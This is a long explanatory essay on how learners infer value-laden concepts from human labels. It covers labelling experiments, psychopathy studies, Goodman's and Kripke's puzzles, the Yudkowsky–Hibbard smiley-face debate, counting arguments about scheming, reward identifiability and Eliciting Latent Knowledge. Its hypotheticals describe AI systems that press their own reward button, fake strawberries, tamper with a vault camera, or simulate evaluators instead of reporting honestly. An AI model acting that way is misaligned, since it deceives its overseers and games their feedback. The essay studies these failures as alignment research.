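Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments, which the researchers chose because at least one feature was arguably present. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In the descriptive condition, labellers said whether each of the three features was present, without knowing that there was a rule. The researchers counted a yes to any feature as a violation. In the normative condition, labellers read the rule, said whether the object broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each object in each condition,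 and nobody took part in both conditions of the same setting.

In all four settings, the feature labels implied more violations than people found when they judged the rule directly. The last column of the table is the safer measure of this because it counts the direction of each difference, and chance inflates the figures that ignore direction. If a fifth of all labellers would call an object a violation, two random groups of twenty would differ on it by about ten percentage points on average, even if everyone had answered the same question. With direction counted, these chance differences mostly cancel out across 2,000 objects.

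The researchers also tested each object separately. Labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with clothes and dogs in between. Such a test can flag up to 5% of objects by chance, so the figure for comments is no evidence that people judged particular comments differently. The differences were mostly larger among contentious objects, defined as those with at least 20% disagreement among the descriptive labellers. About 63% of the contentious meals received significantly different labels.

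The researchers also asked a third group about the features and told them the purpose, for example that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school. This tested whether the normative labels differed only because those labellers knew more about the setting. An outfit can show a lot of skin for an office and not much for a party, the kind of shifting standard that Väyrynen described. The third group's labels still differed significantly from the normative ones in every setting, and on as many as half of the contentious objects. For meals and dogs, knowing the purpose made no significant difference to the feature labels. For comments, knowing the purpose raised the share of objects with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.

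The order of the questions was another possible cause. In an older experiment by Simon and Mahan, jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant committed the act. But when Balagopalan and colleagues varied the order on part of their data, the verdicts didn't change significantly. Asking whether an object complied with the rule instead of whether it violated the rule also made no significant difference.

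Some of the gap may come from the way the researchers combined the feature labels. Someone who answers three questions about each object, and mistakenly says yes 5% of the time, will imply a violation for about 14% of objects with none of the features. This can't easily explain the whole gap, because the normative labellers also marked individual features less often, for 11 of the 12 features. Their marks are weaker evidence than their verdicts, though, since someone who has just said that an outfit is acceptable has a reason not to mark anything wrong with it.

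### What the classifiers learned

The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new objects, treating the normative verdicts as correct. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier published in 2016, and ALBERT, a small language model published in 2020. Classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Accuracy fell about as much as if the researchers had corrupted 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarded 50 to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching from feature labels to normative labels raised ALBERT's accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing ALBERT with a larger model trained on the feature labels raised accuracy by 2.1%.

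These classifiers are old, so the sizes of the losses may not apply to current models, but the difference between the two groups of people doesn't depend on any classifier. A better learner might do worse in one respect, by reproducing the harsher labels more faithfully.

### Holistic judgment or leniency

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgment "cannot be neatly decomposed into factual prediction and rule application". This sounds like McDowell's objection to dividing value judgments into a description and an attitude. But they also offer the simpler interpretation that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone.

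Suppose a labeller thinks there is a probability *p* that a skirt counts as short. Let *a* be the cost of wrongly answering yes and *b* the cost of wrongly answering no. The expected cost of answering yes is (1 − *p*)*a*, and the expected cost of answering no is *pb*. Yes is therefore the better answer if

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the labeller should say yes whenever *p* is above one half. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, *p* must be above three quarters. Someone who is 60% sure that the skirt is short will then call it short when asked only about its length, but say that it doesn't break the dress code when asked about the rule. Her belief about the skirt and her understanding of "short" are the same in both cases.

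This explanation fits the direction of the gap and its size on contentious objects, but it fits the differences between settings less well. The gap was larger for meals than for outfits or comments, even though wrongly judging an outfit or a comment means accusing a person and wrongly judging a photograph of a meal does not. This may be because "high sugar content" is vague and leaves plenty of room for doubt.

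Alternatively, the normative labellers may have considered the rule's purpose. A bowl of rice contains less than a full serving of vegetables, but someone who thinks the policy is meant to stop unhealthy lunches might not call it a violation. In that case, the listed features would not determine the judgment, even for a labeller who was certain about them. Balagopalan told MIT News that the team hadn't explicitly tested why the gap arises. An experiment that varied the penalty for breaking the rule, or asked for degrees of confidence, could help distinguish these explanations.

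The study gives McDowell little support. He thought that cruel acts might have no neutral feature in common, whereas the rules in the study had a complete neutral definition from the start. The study does show that people may label cases differently under two concepts even when the concepts necessarily apply to the same cases. A developer who asked people about a perfect neutral substitute for a value-laden concept could therefore get different verdicts than by asking about the concept itself.

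Which labels a developer should want is also debatable. If leniency explains the gap, the descriptive labellers may have been just as accurate about the skirts. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the normative verdicts as the target because an automated judge is supposed to reproduce human judgments, but they leave open whether people judge better by settling the facts first. They also warn that Mechanical Turk workers may vary less than other labellers. They planned to repeat the experiment with experts such as doctors and lawyers, but no replication seems to have appeared by late 2026.

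*NoRA* (2026), a test of how well models judge what to do next in scenes filmed from a person's own viewpoint, still asks annotators to keep facts and evaluations apart. They had to list 5 to 10 descriptive facts about each scene, describing what was visible and avoiding thick words such as "rude" and "irresponsible" where possible. They then linked the facts to reasons for acting, such as safety or politeness. This keeps evaluative words out of the list, but the annotators know that a judgment will follow. In the 2023 experiments, people who were judging a rule reported fewer features, so knowing this may influence which facts annotators write down.

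### Offenders with blunted moral emotion

Most of the labellers in these experiments presumably had ordinary feelings about threats and insults. People with marked psychopathic traits may be closer to McDowell's outsider, who can't enter into the outlook behind a value word. Psychologists usually measure psychopathy with a checklist by Robert Hare (not the philosopher R. M. Hare), which covers traits such as dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and guilt. If people need to feel for victims to recognise moral wrongs, those who score high on the checklist should be bad at classifying them.

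The *moral/conventional task* tests whether people distinguish moral transgressions from breaches of convention. An experimenter describes a transgression, such as a pupil talking in class or hitting another child, and asks whether it would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. Most people think the teacher's permission makes talking acceptable but not hitting. According to the psychologist R. J. R. Blair, healthy children distinguish the two kinds of transgression from the age of 39 months.

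In 1995 Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, and the psychopathic group did not reliably make the distinction. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that their mistakes were not the ones a lack of moral understanding would suggest. People who saw morality as just another set of rules should have said that hitting was acceptable once the teacher allowed it, but the psychopathic offenders tended to say that none of the acts was acceptable, whoever allowed it. Blair suggested that they were trying to appear reformed to get an early release. Their answers could also mean that they regarded all rules as moral ones.

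Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task to remove the incentive to condemn everything. They gave a list of transgressions to 109 incarcerated offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and to a comparison group of healthy people outside prison, and told both groups that exactly half of the acts were wrong regardless of any rule. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well offenders sorted the list, but IQ did, as did some components of the psychopathy score, including, as Levy reports, the emotional one. The researchers concluded only that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

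The two results are compatible. An offender who considers hitting worse than talking in class, but calls both wrong whatever the teacher says, would fail Blair's version. The same offender could pass the later version by ranking the transgressions correctly and dividing the list in the middle. A person's ranking of cases and threshold for condemning them can vary separately, and may have done so in the labelling experiments.

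A study of 115 adolescent offenders, *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (2010), supports the same conclusion. Under normal rules, groups with high, medium and low psychopathy scores did not differ in their ability to distinguish moral from conventional transgressions. The high scorers tended to find both kinds more permissible, so their threshold seems to have moved in the opposite direction from that of Blair's subjects.

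Levy also objects that offenders in the 2012 test were asked to predict what most people would call wrong, whereas Blair had asked for their own opinion. An anthropologist can make such predictions about a society whose morals she rejects, just as the atheist guide can pick out the jokes that villagers call blasphemous. Success on the test therefore shows that offenders know how others use moral words, but not that they believe the verdicts.

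*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which American Mechanical Turk workers said either whether they personally found an action acceptable or whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. They may therefore be slightly worse than others even at judging what society accepts.

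Any differences between the moral judgments of psychopathic people and those of others are small on average. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and at 0.10 with less advanced moral reasoning. Each correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people. However, the analysis didn't cover the moral/conventional task, and an average can hide larger differences on particular kinds of case. For instance, Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic people judged accidental harms more permissible than others did. Because the agent in an accident means no harm, other people may condemn it mainly in reaction to the victim's suffering.

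Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who helped design the 2012 test, now thinks that psychopathic people don't make moral judgments in the ordinary sense. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* he describes a study that measured prisoners' automatic responses to words such as "murder". Words for moral wrongs triggered negative responses within a second in prisoners with low psychopathy scores. The effect was much weaker or absent in prisoners with high scores, although they responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. He concludes that they use moral language "in inverted commas", like the speakers R. M. Hare described.

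If he is right, people can classify wrongs correctly without having the usual feelings about them. But the priming study measured reactions, not classifications, and it can't settle whether having those reactions is part of grasping the concept. It is also uncertain whether psychopathic people lack the usual feelings. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* notes that a 2025 systematic review by Larsen and colleagues re-examined whether people who score high on the checklist lack empathy.

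None of this refutes McDowell, who expected the outsider to fail on new cases. The moral/conventional task mostly uses familiar transgressions, such as hitting and talking in class, and adult offenders have heard other people's verdicts on these since childhood. A person could learn those verdicts without sharing the concern behind them, and so could a language model that matches human moral ratings. A harder test would use unfamiliar acts that ordinary people judge alike but that sound harmless when described neutrally, like the polite remark about the failed exam.

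## Why a finite set of judgments fits many concepts

A learner that agrees with people about familiar cases can still treat unfamiliar ones in many ways. If there are few enough kinds of case, we can count these ways.

Suppose a program records three yes-or-no features of every remark: whether it insults its reader, whether the sender means to hurt, and whether the sender and reader are close friends. It can then distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of remark. A concept based on these features must include or exclude each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. Suppose also that people have labelled five of the eight kinds.

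| Insult? | Meant to hurt? | Close friends? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Cruel |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Cruel |
| Yes | No | Yes | Not cruel |
| No | No | No | Not cruel |
| No | No | Yes | Not cruel |
| Yes | No | No | No label |
| No | Yes | No | No label |
| No | Yes | Yes | No label |

Each unlabelled kind could go either way, so 2³ = 8 concepts fit all five labels perfectly. Four of them are easy to describe:

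- remarks meant to hurt
- insults meant to hurt
- insults, except harmless teasing between close friends
- remarks meant to hurt, and all insults to people who aren't close friends

The polite note about the failed exam belongs to the seventh row. It is cruel under the first and last concepts but not under the other two.

Any unlabelled kind is cruel under four of the eight fitting concepts and not cruel under the other four. Someone who considered all eight equally likely would therefore have learned nothing about the unlabelled kinds from the five labels. A sixth label would leave four concepts and a seventh would leave two. Only the eighth would leave one, and by then no kinds would be left to predict.

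In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky considers black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts, meaning ways to divide the images into positive and negative examples. A learner with no preference among these concepts would need a label for every possible image to identify the intended one.

### Grue

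More labels don't help distinguish rival concepts if the concepts agree on every labeled case. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to make this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) defines an object as *grue* if it is green before some specified time and blue thereafter. If that time is the start of 2050, every observation of a green emerald before then fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but only the second hypothesis predicts that emeralds will be blue in 2050.

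Nobody believes this, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) lists several attempts, such as the objection that the definition of "grue" refers to a time. Goodman answered that this depends on which words one starts with. If "bleen" means blue before 2050 and green thereafter, people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before 2050 and bleen thereafter. To them, "green" would be the word whose definition refers to a time.

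Goodman concluded that learning from experience requires distinguishing *projectible* predicates, which people may extend from observed cases to new ones, from other predicates. He thought "green" was projectible because it was better *entrenched* than "grue", meaning people had used it in many more past predictions. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, objects that facts about entrenchment are no more accessible than facts about which classes matter in nature. People's past predictions about emeralds fit "grue" too, so it isn't obvious what makes "green" the predicate they were using.

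The grue example adds to the count by showing that calling the unwanted concepts complicated doesn't rule them out, because how complicated a concept looks depends on the vocabulary. In the table, "meant to hurt" is simple because the program has a column for it. A program that recorded only words and punctuation would need a very long rule to express the same concept.

### Quus

Dorst's objection leads to a puzzle that Saul Kripke published in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. A woman who has never added a number as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If that is what she meant, she should answer 5 to keep using the word as she has before.

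All her past answers fit both functions. The sceptic lets her remember everything she has ever done and thought, and asks which fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes through the candidates that Kripke rejects. She may have learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can give the words of the instruction a deviant interpretation too. She may be disposed to answer 125, but some numbers are too long for her to have any disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only there. Addition may be the simpler hypothesis, but simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about a fact, and the sceptic denies that there is a fact for them to be about. (Kripke's own solution appeals to the practice of a community.)

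In Goodman's puzzle, we take the meaning of "green" for granted and have to decide which prediction to make. Kripke's puzzle raises doubt about what the labelers meant by their words. Their past uses of "cruel" are finite, like the program's training set, so a developer can't tell from those uses alone which of the eight concepts they had in mind.

In practice, the developer can ask the labellers about the polite note, and most will answer at once. Kripke called the sceptic's hypothesis "absolutely wild". The puzzle has more practical importance when the labellers disagree or have no ready answer, because the concept they meant may then be indeterminate.

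### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, wrote *Magical Categories* during a long dispute with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, had argued that written laws could not make intelligent machines safe, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He proposed that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as a permanent source of reward. Hibbard also warned that a machine maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

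Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in 2003 that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine's objective. Hibbard (2003) replied there that an intelligent machine would form a model of the world that connected happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that babies begin with simple responses to warmth, milk and smiles, which grow into a rich set of values about their mothers.

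In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied by email that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do, and that nobody should assume it would fail at distinctions "trivial to current humans". In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the scenario contradicts itself because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

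Yudkowsky responded by separating *discriminating* from *classifying*. The machine could easily discriminate between the two images because their pixels differ, but that difference doesn't determine whether both belong in the category "smile". Nothing in an image marks it as a positive example. Someone sorting paintings might put the Mona Lisa with the smiles, even though she is only paint. Hibbard excludes molecular smiley faces because he knows what he wants the machine to do. Yudkowsky (2006) also pointed out by email that the machine can't make molecular smiley faces early in its development, so nobody has a reason to correct it about them then.

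*Magical Categories* illustrates the problem with a story that may not be true and whose source Yudkowsky could not trace. Researchers working for the US Army train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classifies another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

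As a parable, the story shows why success on held-back examples from the same source isn't enough. Yudkowsky also pointed out in the emails that if the researchers had wanted a weather detector, and the network had learned from the same photographs to find tanks instead, they would have thought *that* was stupid.

In his best reply, later in June, Hibbard (2006) argued that people broadly agree on classifications and could not understand each other otherwise. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn this consensus, which clearly excludes molecular smiley faces. He had already changed his design in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning from people's agreement about who was happy. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the machine might manufacture things that resembled people saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

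Richard Loosemore, a critic of such scenarios, sided with Hibbard. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he argues that an intelligent system would know that its reasoning could go wrong, and would treat its programmers' protests as evidence that it had. But a system can know that its programmers meant something else and still act on its own objective. That knowledge affects its behaviour only if the objective gives some weight to what they meant. Hibbard tried to add that weight in his revised design.

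The dispute ended without agreement. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake: the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the argument about smiley faces was wrong, but said his admission made it moot.

### Values that leave no trace in the labels

*Magical Categories* goes beyond the claim that many concepts fit the same labels. Yudkowsky argues that when people draw a category to serve their values, its boundary depends on many values at once, and on moral reasoning they do only when a new kind of case turns up. If a consideration played no part in producing the labels, a learner can't recover it from them.

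His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. If a machine were trained on pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, even perfectly accurate labels would not help it decide whether ending Schiavo's life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so people could label the pictures without considering the questions her case raised.

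This is convincing about the pictures, but a machine could learn from other things too. Greek authors also wrote about suicide, medicine and what makes a life worth living, and some of what they wrote bears on Schiavo's case. It doesn't settle the case, and neither did the much larger body of argument available to her family, the courts and the public, who disagreed bitterly. Perhaps the concept of murder had no definite boundary in her case until people argued about it. If so, the labellers didn't already have an answer that the machine failed to find.

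### What a count can predict

A count of the concepts that fit doesn't predict which one a program will learn, because learners don't choose among them at random. Suppose a learner begins by giving each concept *c* a probability *P*(*c*), and rules out every concept that disagrees with a label. The probability of each remaining concept is then

*P*(*c* | labels) = *P*(*c*) / (the sum of *P*(*c′*) over all concepts *c′* that fit).

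The denominator is the same for all the remaining concepts, so the ratio between any two of their probabilities is the same as before training. The labels eliminate some concepts, and the learner's *inductive bias* ranks the rest. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well, such as the design of a neural network, the training procedure, or what the network learned from earlier data. Yudkowsky calls supervised learning "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias". People disagree about how often the bias of real systems favours the intended concept.

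Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, think that an objective matching human judgments on training cases usually does preserve the intended concept. They criticize an argument that advanced AIs will probably become schemers, which behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. The argument's premise is that more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. Their parody uses the same reasoning to conclude that neural networks can't learn to add.

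In one cited experiment, a network trained on 992 addition problems, each using a pair of numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 problems right. Almost all of these functions are useless on other problems, and one drawn at random would have one chance in 19,999 of getting any particular new sum right. But the network did learn to add numbers it had not seen. Larger networks can represent even more of these useless functions, yet they usually generalise better than small ones.

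Networks can also learn solutions that fit the training data but are useless on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on a second set of examples. These networks classified their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. A network trained in the ordinary way was perfect on the training data and scored 98.5% on new data. Both kinds of network fit the training labels, so the difference must come from the training procedure.

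Counting is also weak because the result depends on what one counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, illustrates this with an old puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The probability that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inside the circle is 1/3 if one picks its two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random. The puzzle has no single answer unless one specifies how to choose the line. The post's author adds in a comment that most genomes that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce one without legs, but evolution reliably produces legs.

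Defenders of counting replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. In a comment on their post, Steven Byrnes argued that one should count programs instead of functions, and that counting then amounts to preferring simplicity. Suppose every program is 20 bits long and the computer ignores any bits left over after the instructions end. A rule that takes 5 bits to write leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs implement it. A rule that takes 15 bits leaves 5 free, so only 2⁵ = 32 programs do. A random program is therefore 1,024 times as likely to implement the short rule. Counted this way, a general method of addition is more likely than a list of 992 answers followed by nonsense, so the parody fails.

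This makes counting workable as a method, but it doesn't show that the intended concept will be selected, because the simplest rule that fits may be a different one. Belrose and Pope had also questioned whether "simple" has a definite meaning. If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, then "simpler" just means "likelier". The speakers in Goodman's example, whose language includes the word "grue", would have raised the same objection.

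Another commenter gave an example that supports both sides. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran to the right and ignored it. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training games fixed the problem. The program had learned the wrong rule, but one simple enough for a person to guess, so a few well-chosen examples could rule it out without also ruling out the vast number of stranger rules that fitted the original training games.

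Current language models explain, when asked, that filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces would not make people happy. This supports Hibbard's prediction that an intelligent machine could learn the human consensus, and it shows that a model that has also read a great deal of human writing can learn the category from examples. But people have written about molecular smiley faces for twenty years, so they are no longer an unfamiliar case. The answers also don't show that a separate score, learned only from pictures of faces, would exclude them. And a system that searches for high-scoring outputs may find errors that nobody has thought to ask about.

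### Reward functions that fit the same preferences

The same problem arises when people compare a system's behaviour instead of labelling it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited feedback. In their setting, a system moves from one state to another by taking actions, and a reward function gives a number to each step. The value of a sequence is the sum of these numbers, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1.

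Consider a chatbot that can make a cruel joke or give a kind reply. After the joke it can apologise or stop, and then the conversation ends. Let γ be ½.

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Step: cruel joke | −4 | 0 |
| Step: apology after the joke | 2 | −6 |
| Step: stopping after the joke without an apology | 0 | −8 |
| Step: kind reply | 0 | 0 |
| Step: stopping after the kind reply | 0 | 0 |
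| **Whole conversation: joke, then apology** | −4 + ½ × 2 = **−3** | 0 + ½ × (−6) = **−3** |
| **Whole conversation: joke, no apology** | −4 + ½ × 0 = **−4** | 0 + ½ × (−8) = **−4** |
| **Whole conversation: kind reply** | **0** | **0** |

The first function penalises the joke and rewards the apology, while the second treats the joke as harmless and penalises the apology. But every complete conversation has the same total under both, so no number of comparisons between complete conversations could show which function is right.

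Skalse and colleagues' general formula for such pairs is

*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where the system takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in state *s′*, and Φ gives a number to each state. In the example, Φ is 8 when the user is hurt and 0 otherwise. Entering the hurt state adds ½ × 8 = 4. Leaving it subtracts 8, which counts for half as much because it happens one step later, so the two changes cancel. The totals stay the same distance apart as long as Φ has the same value in every starting state and is 0 once the conversation is over.

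Comparisons between parts of conversations would distinguish the two functions. If annotators saw the joke alone and the kind reply alone, they would prefer the reply under the first function and be indifferent under the second. Unlimited comparisons between parts of every length would determine all the rewards except those for impossible steps.

This result depends on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the frequency of annotators' mistakes indicates how far apart two totals are. Perfectly consistent annotators would reveal only the order of the totals, which isn't enough to determine whether a guaranteed middling conversation is better than an even chance of the best one or the worst.

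Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in the intended application. Both functions in the table make the kind reply the chatbot's best choice, and adding terms of this form never changes which behaviour is best, whatever the environment. A developer can therefore ignore the difference when only training the chatbot, but not when using the scores to find cruel remarks, because the second function would pass the joke and flag the apology.

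The ambiguity is more serious when a system learns a reward function in one environment and uses it in another. Suppose a joke amuses half of its audience and hurts the other half. One reward function gives 0 for amusement and −4 for hurt, and another gives −4 for amusement and 0 for hurt. Both give the joke an average of −2, so an expert following either function would behave the same way, and a learner that only watched the expert could not tell which was correct. If the joke hurts nine out of ten people in a new audience and amuses the rest, the averages become −3.6 and −0.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's consequences change between environments, demonstrations from the old environment are compatible with any average reward for that action in the new one.

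Comparisons between sequences would distinguish these two functions, since annotators would see who was hurt. But the comparisons don't constrain the reward for steps the system could not take during training, such as making molecular smiley faces, which a machine early in its development cannot do. Developers can also ask annotators about imagined cases, but only those that someone has thought of.

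The theorems assume unlimited data and annotators who behave exactly as modeled, so real feedback is consistent with more functions than the theorems describe. Like the count of 256 concepts, the theorems establish which functions fit, but not which one a program will learn. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the states a system can reach in use are very different from those it could reach in training, the learned reward function will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias.

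## Learning the judgment or learning what is judged

Annotators who compare whole conversations can see whether a joke hurt anyone, but people who label single remarks usually see much less. Someone labelling the polite note about the exam reads the words and perhaps a line about the setting, forms a belief about what the sender wanted, and chooses a label. The fact that the sender wanted to humiliate her classmate affects the label through the evidence on the screen and the belief the labeller forms from it.

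A remark meant to hurt usually looks hurtful, and labellers who think a remark is cruel usually click "cruel". A filter could therefore match the labels by tracking the sender's purpose, the look of the words, the labellers' beliefs or the clicks. If a note meant to hurt were so well disguised that every labeller thought it was kind, a filter that tracked the sender's purpose would remove it, but one that tracked the labellers' beliefs would let it through.

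### Strawberries and buttons

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a machine that has to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person places objects on the pedestal, and another watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. "Comes from a strawberry farm", "makes the watcher think it is a strawberry" and "leads to someone pressing the button" might all sort the training objects just as "strawberry" does. (Causal theories of reference face a similar question about which link in a chain a word stands for.)

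After training, the machine can make its own objects. It might make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the watcher, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button. Either way the button goes down, so the label is positive.

The machine could also mistake the image, another link in the causal chain, for the strawberry. The machine receives only pixels, and *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains that the teacher wants to convey that a strawberry *caused* them. In Arbital's example, a machine whose goal concerned images of gloves could achieve it by placing a screen in front of its own webcam and displaying a picture of a glove.

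Arbital argues that concepts later in the chain will fit the labels better. Suppose the watcher sees 1,000 objects. She mistakes ten plastic strawberries for real ones, and once she slips and presses the button by accident when the object is a scarf. "Strawberry" then agrees with 989 labels, "looks like a strawberry to the watcher" with 999, and "leads to someone pressing the button" with all 1,000, including those for real strawberries, which also lead to button presses.

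However, a learner that prefers simple rules might accept eleven errors on past labels rather than model human eyesight. It also learns little from the scarf, because a rule about banana peels won't help with new objects unless the watcher keeps slipping. The plastic strawberries matter more because she will make the same mistake again, so a system that can model her eyesight benefits from doing so. Arbital warns that the problem may therefore appear late, when a system that once understood only fruit comes to understand people.

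Experiments won't correct the machine either. If it tests the button theory by pressing the button when nobody sees a strawberry, it gets a positive label, which confirms the theory. Arbital suggests that the machine instead describe the alternatives in words and ask people which one they meant.

Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, considered having the machine treat the labels as someone's attempt to communicate. A teacher who shows only real strawberries, although plastic ones are available, is conveying that plastic ones don't count. Steiner came to see that the machine would have to identify the teacher as the one communicating, rather than the whole process that produces labels, which includes her mistakes and the button. Identifying the teacher is itself a case of pointing at something in the world, which was the problem to be solved.

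### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, describes a more detailed version of the problem. In it, an automated vault guards a diamond. The vault's main component is a *predictor*, a model that takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage would be judged good. Some of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. They might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond.

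To predict the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a *reporter*, an added component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious plan is to train the reporter on simple situations, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

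Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which of these places contains them. A *human simulator* uses only the predicted footage and the list of actions, and answers with what a person who saw them would believe.

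| What happens | What the camera shows | Label for "Is the diamond still there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A plan nobody can follow swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | None that anyone can trust | No | Yes |

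Neither reporter makes an error in the first three rows, so the labels give no reason to prefer one to the other. If the labellers ever made a mistake, the human simulator would fit the labels better, because it would make the same mistake.

Christiano and colleagues then try to improve the data. They suppose that a person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and supplies the labels. The camera software might have a hundred weaknesses, and the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulated this observer would now get some labels wrong, but one that simulated a more thorough observer, who checked all hundred, would get them right. That second reporter would still be fooled by a plan that no person could understand. They conclude that better data of this kind isn't enough in the worst case, and that training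 also needs some bias towards the direct translator. They don't predict which reporter ordinary training would produce.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into theorems. It calls an answer *honest* if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. One theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favour any of the systems that do equally well in training, it can't guarantee honesty, because it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. Another theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that a system can learn, every system that maximises its score under all conditions must simulate the evaluator, though random mistakes don't have this effect.

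Real training methods have an inductive bias, so they are not indifferent. The first theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest system, but leaves open how often it would. The second theorem's conclusion is harder to avoid, but real systems don't maximise their scores under all conditions.

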